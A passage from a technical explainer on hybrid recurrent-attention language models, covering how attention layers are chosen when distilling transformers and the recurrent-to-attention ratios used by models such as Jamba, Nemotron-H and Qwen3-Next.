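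Placement matters far more here than it did for Waleffe and colleagues. Keeping layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 instead of 1, 5, 9 and 13 raised the retrieval score by 9 points with the same number of heads. This is probably because a trained transformer already has its retrieval heads in particular layers, whereas a hybrid trained from scratch can form them wherever it has attention, so even spacing works well.

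Other methods select whole layers. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer's importance with a small amount of training on ordinary text. This worked better than spacing the attention layers evenly or using methods that rely on special diagnostic data. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) looks for the layers that matter most for recall, and *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) replaces layers greedily to suit one task.

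Scoring layers one at a time can misjudge which attention layers induction needs, because the induction circuit spans two layers. A layer of previous-token heads may look essential in the original transformer even though a recurrent layer can easily replace it. Two layers with similar induction heads may each look dispensable even though the model needs one of them. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) addresses this by learning gates for all layers together, so the selection accounts for how layers depend on or duplicate one another.

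### The number developers choose

The next table compares hybrids that developers trained from scratch. It leaves out MLP layers, so that the ratios are comparable.

| Model | Year | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 2024 | 7 |
| Hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues | 2024 | 6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 2024 | 6 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 2025 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 3 |

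All of these models have more attention layers than induction requires. With a fixed ratio, the number of attention layers grows with depth, while the minimum for induction stays at one. Qwen3-Next, for example, has attention in 12 of its 48 layers.

Developers choose these ratios for overall quality, and the published comparisons rarely measure induction. Waleffe and colleagues chose their share of attention layers by loss, and their best 24-layer model had two, one more than the minimum. Jamba's developers looked at loss and general benchmarks. They found no benefit from twice as much attention, which suggests that a model with a ratio of 1 to 7 already has enough for induction, but doesn't show how much further the share could be reduced.

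Exact lookup apparently doesn't require more attention layers as texts get longer. With four attention layers, Jamba could find a single statement in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and the hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues handled lookups in long phone books with the same number. That hybrid had more difficulty with three tests that require combining information from several documents. Such questions can require one lookup to build on another, which, according to the theory, takes additional attention layers.
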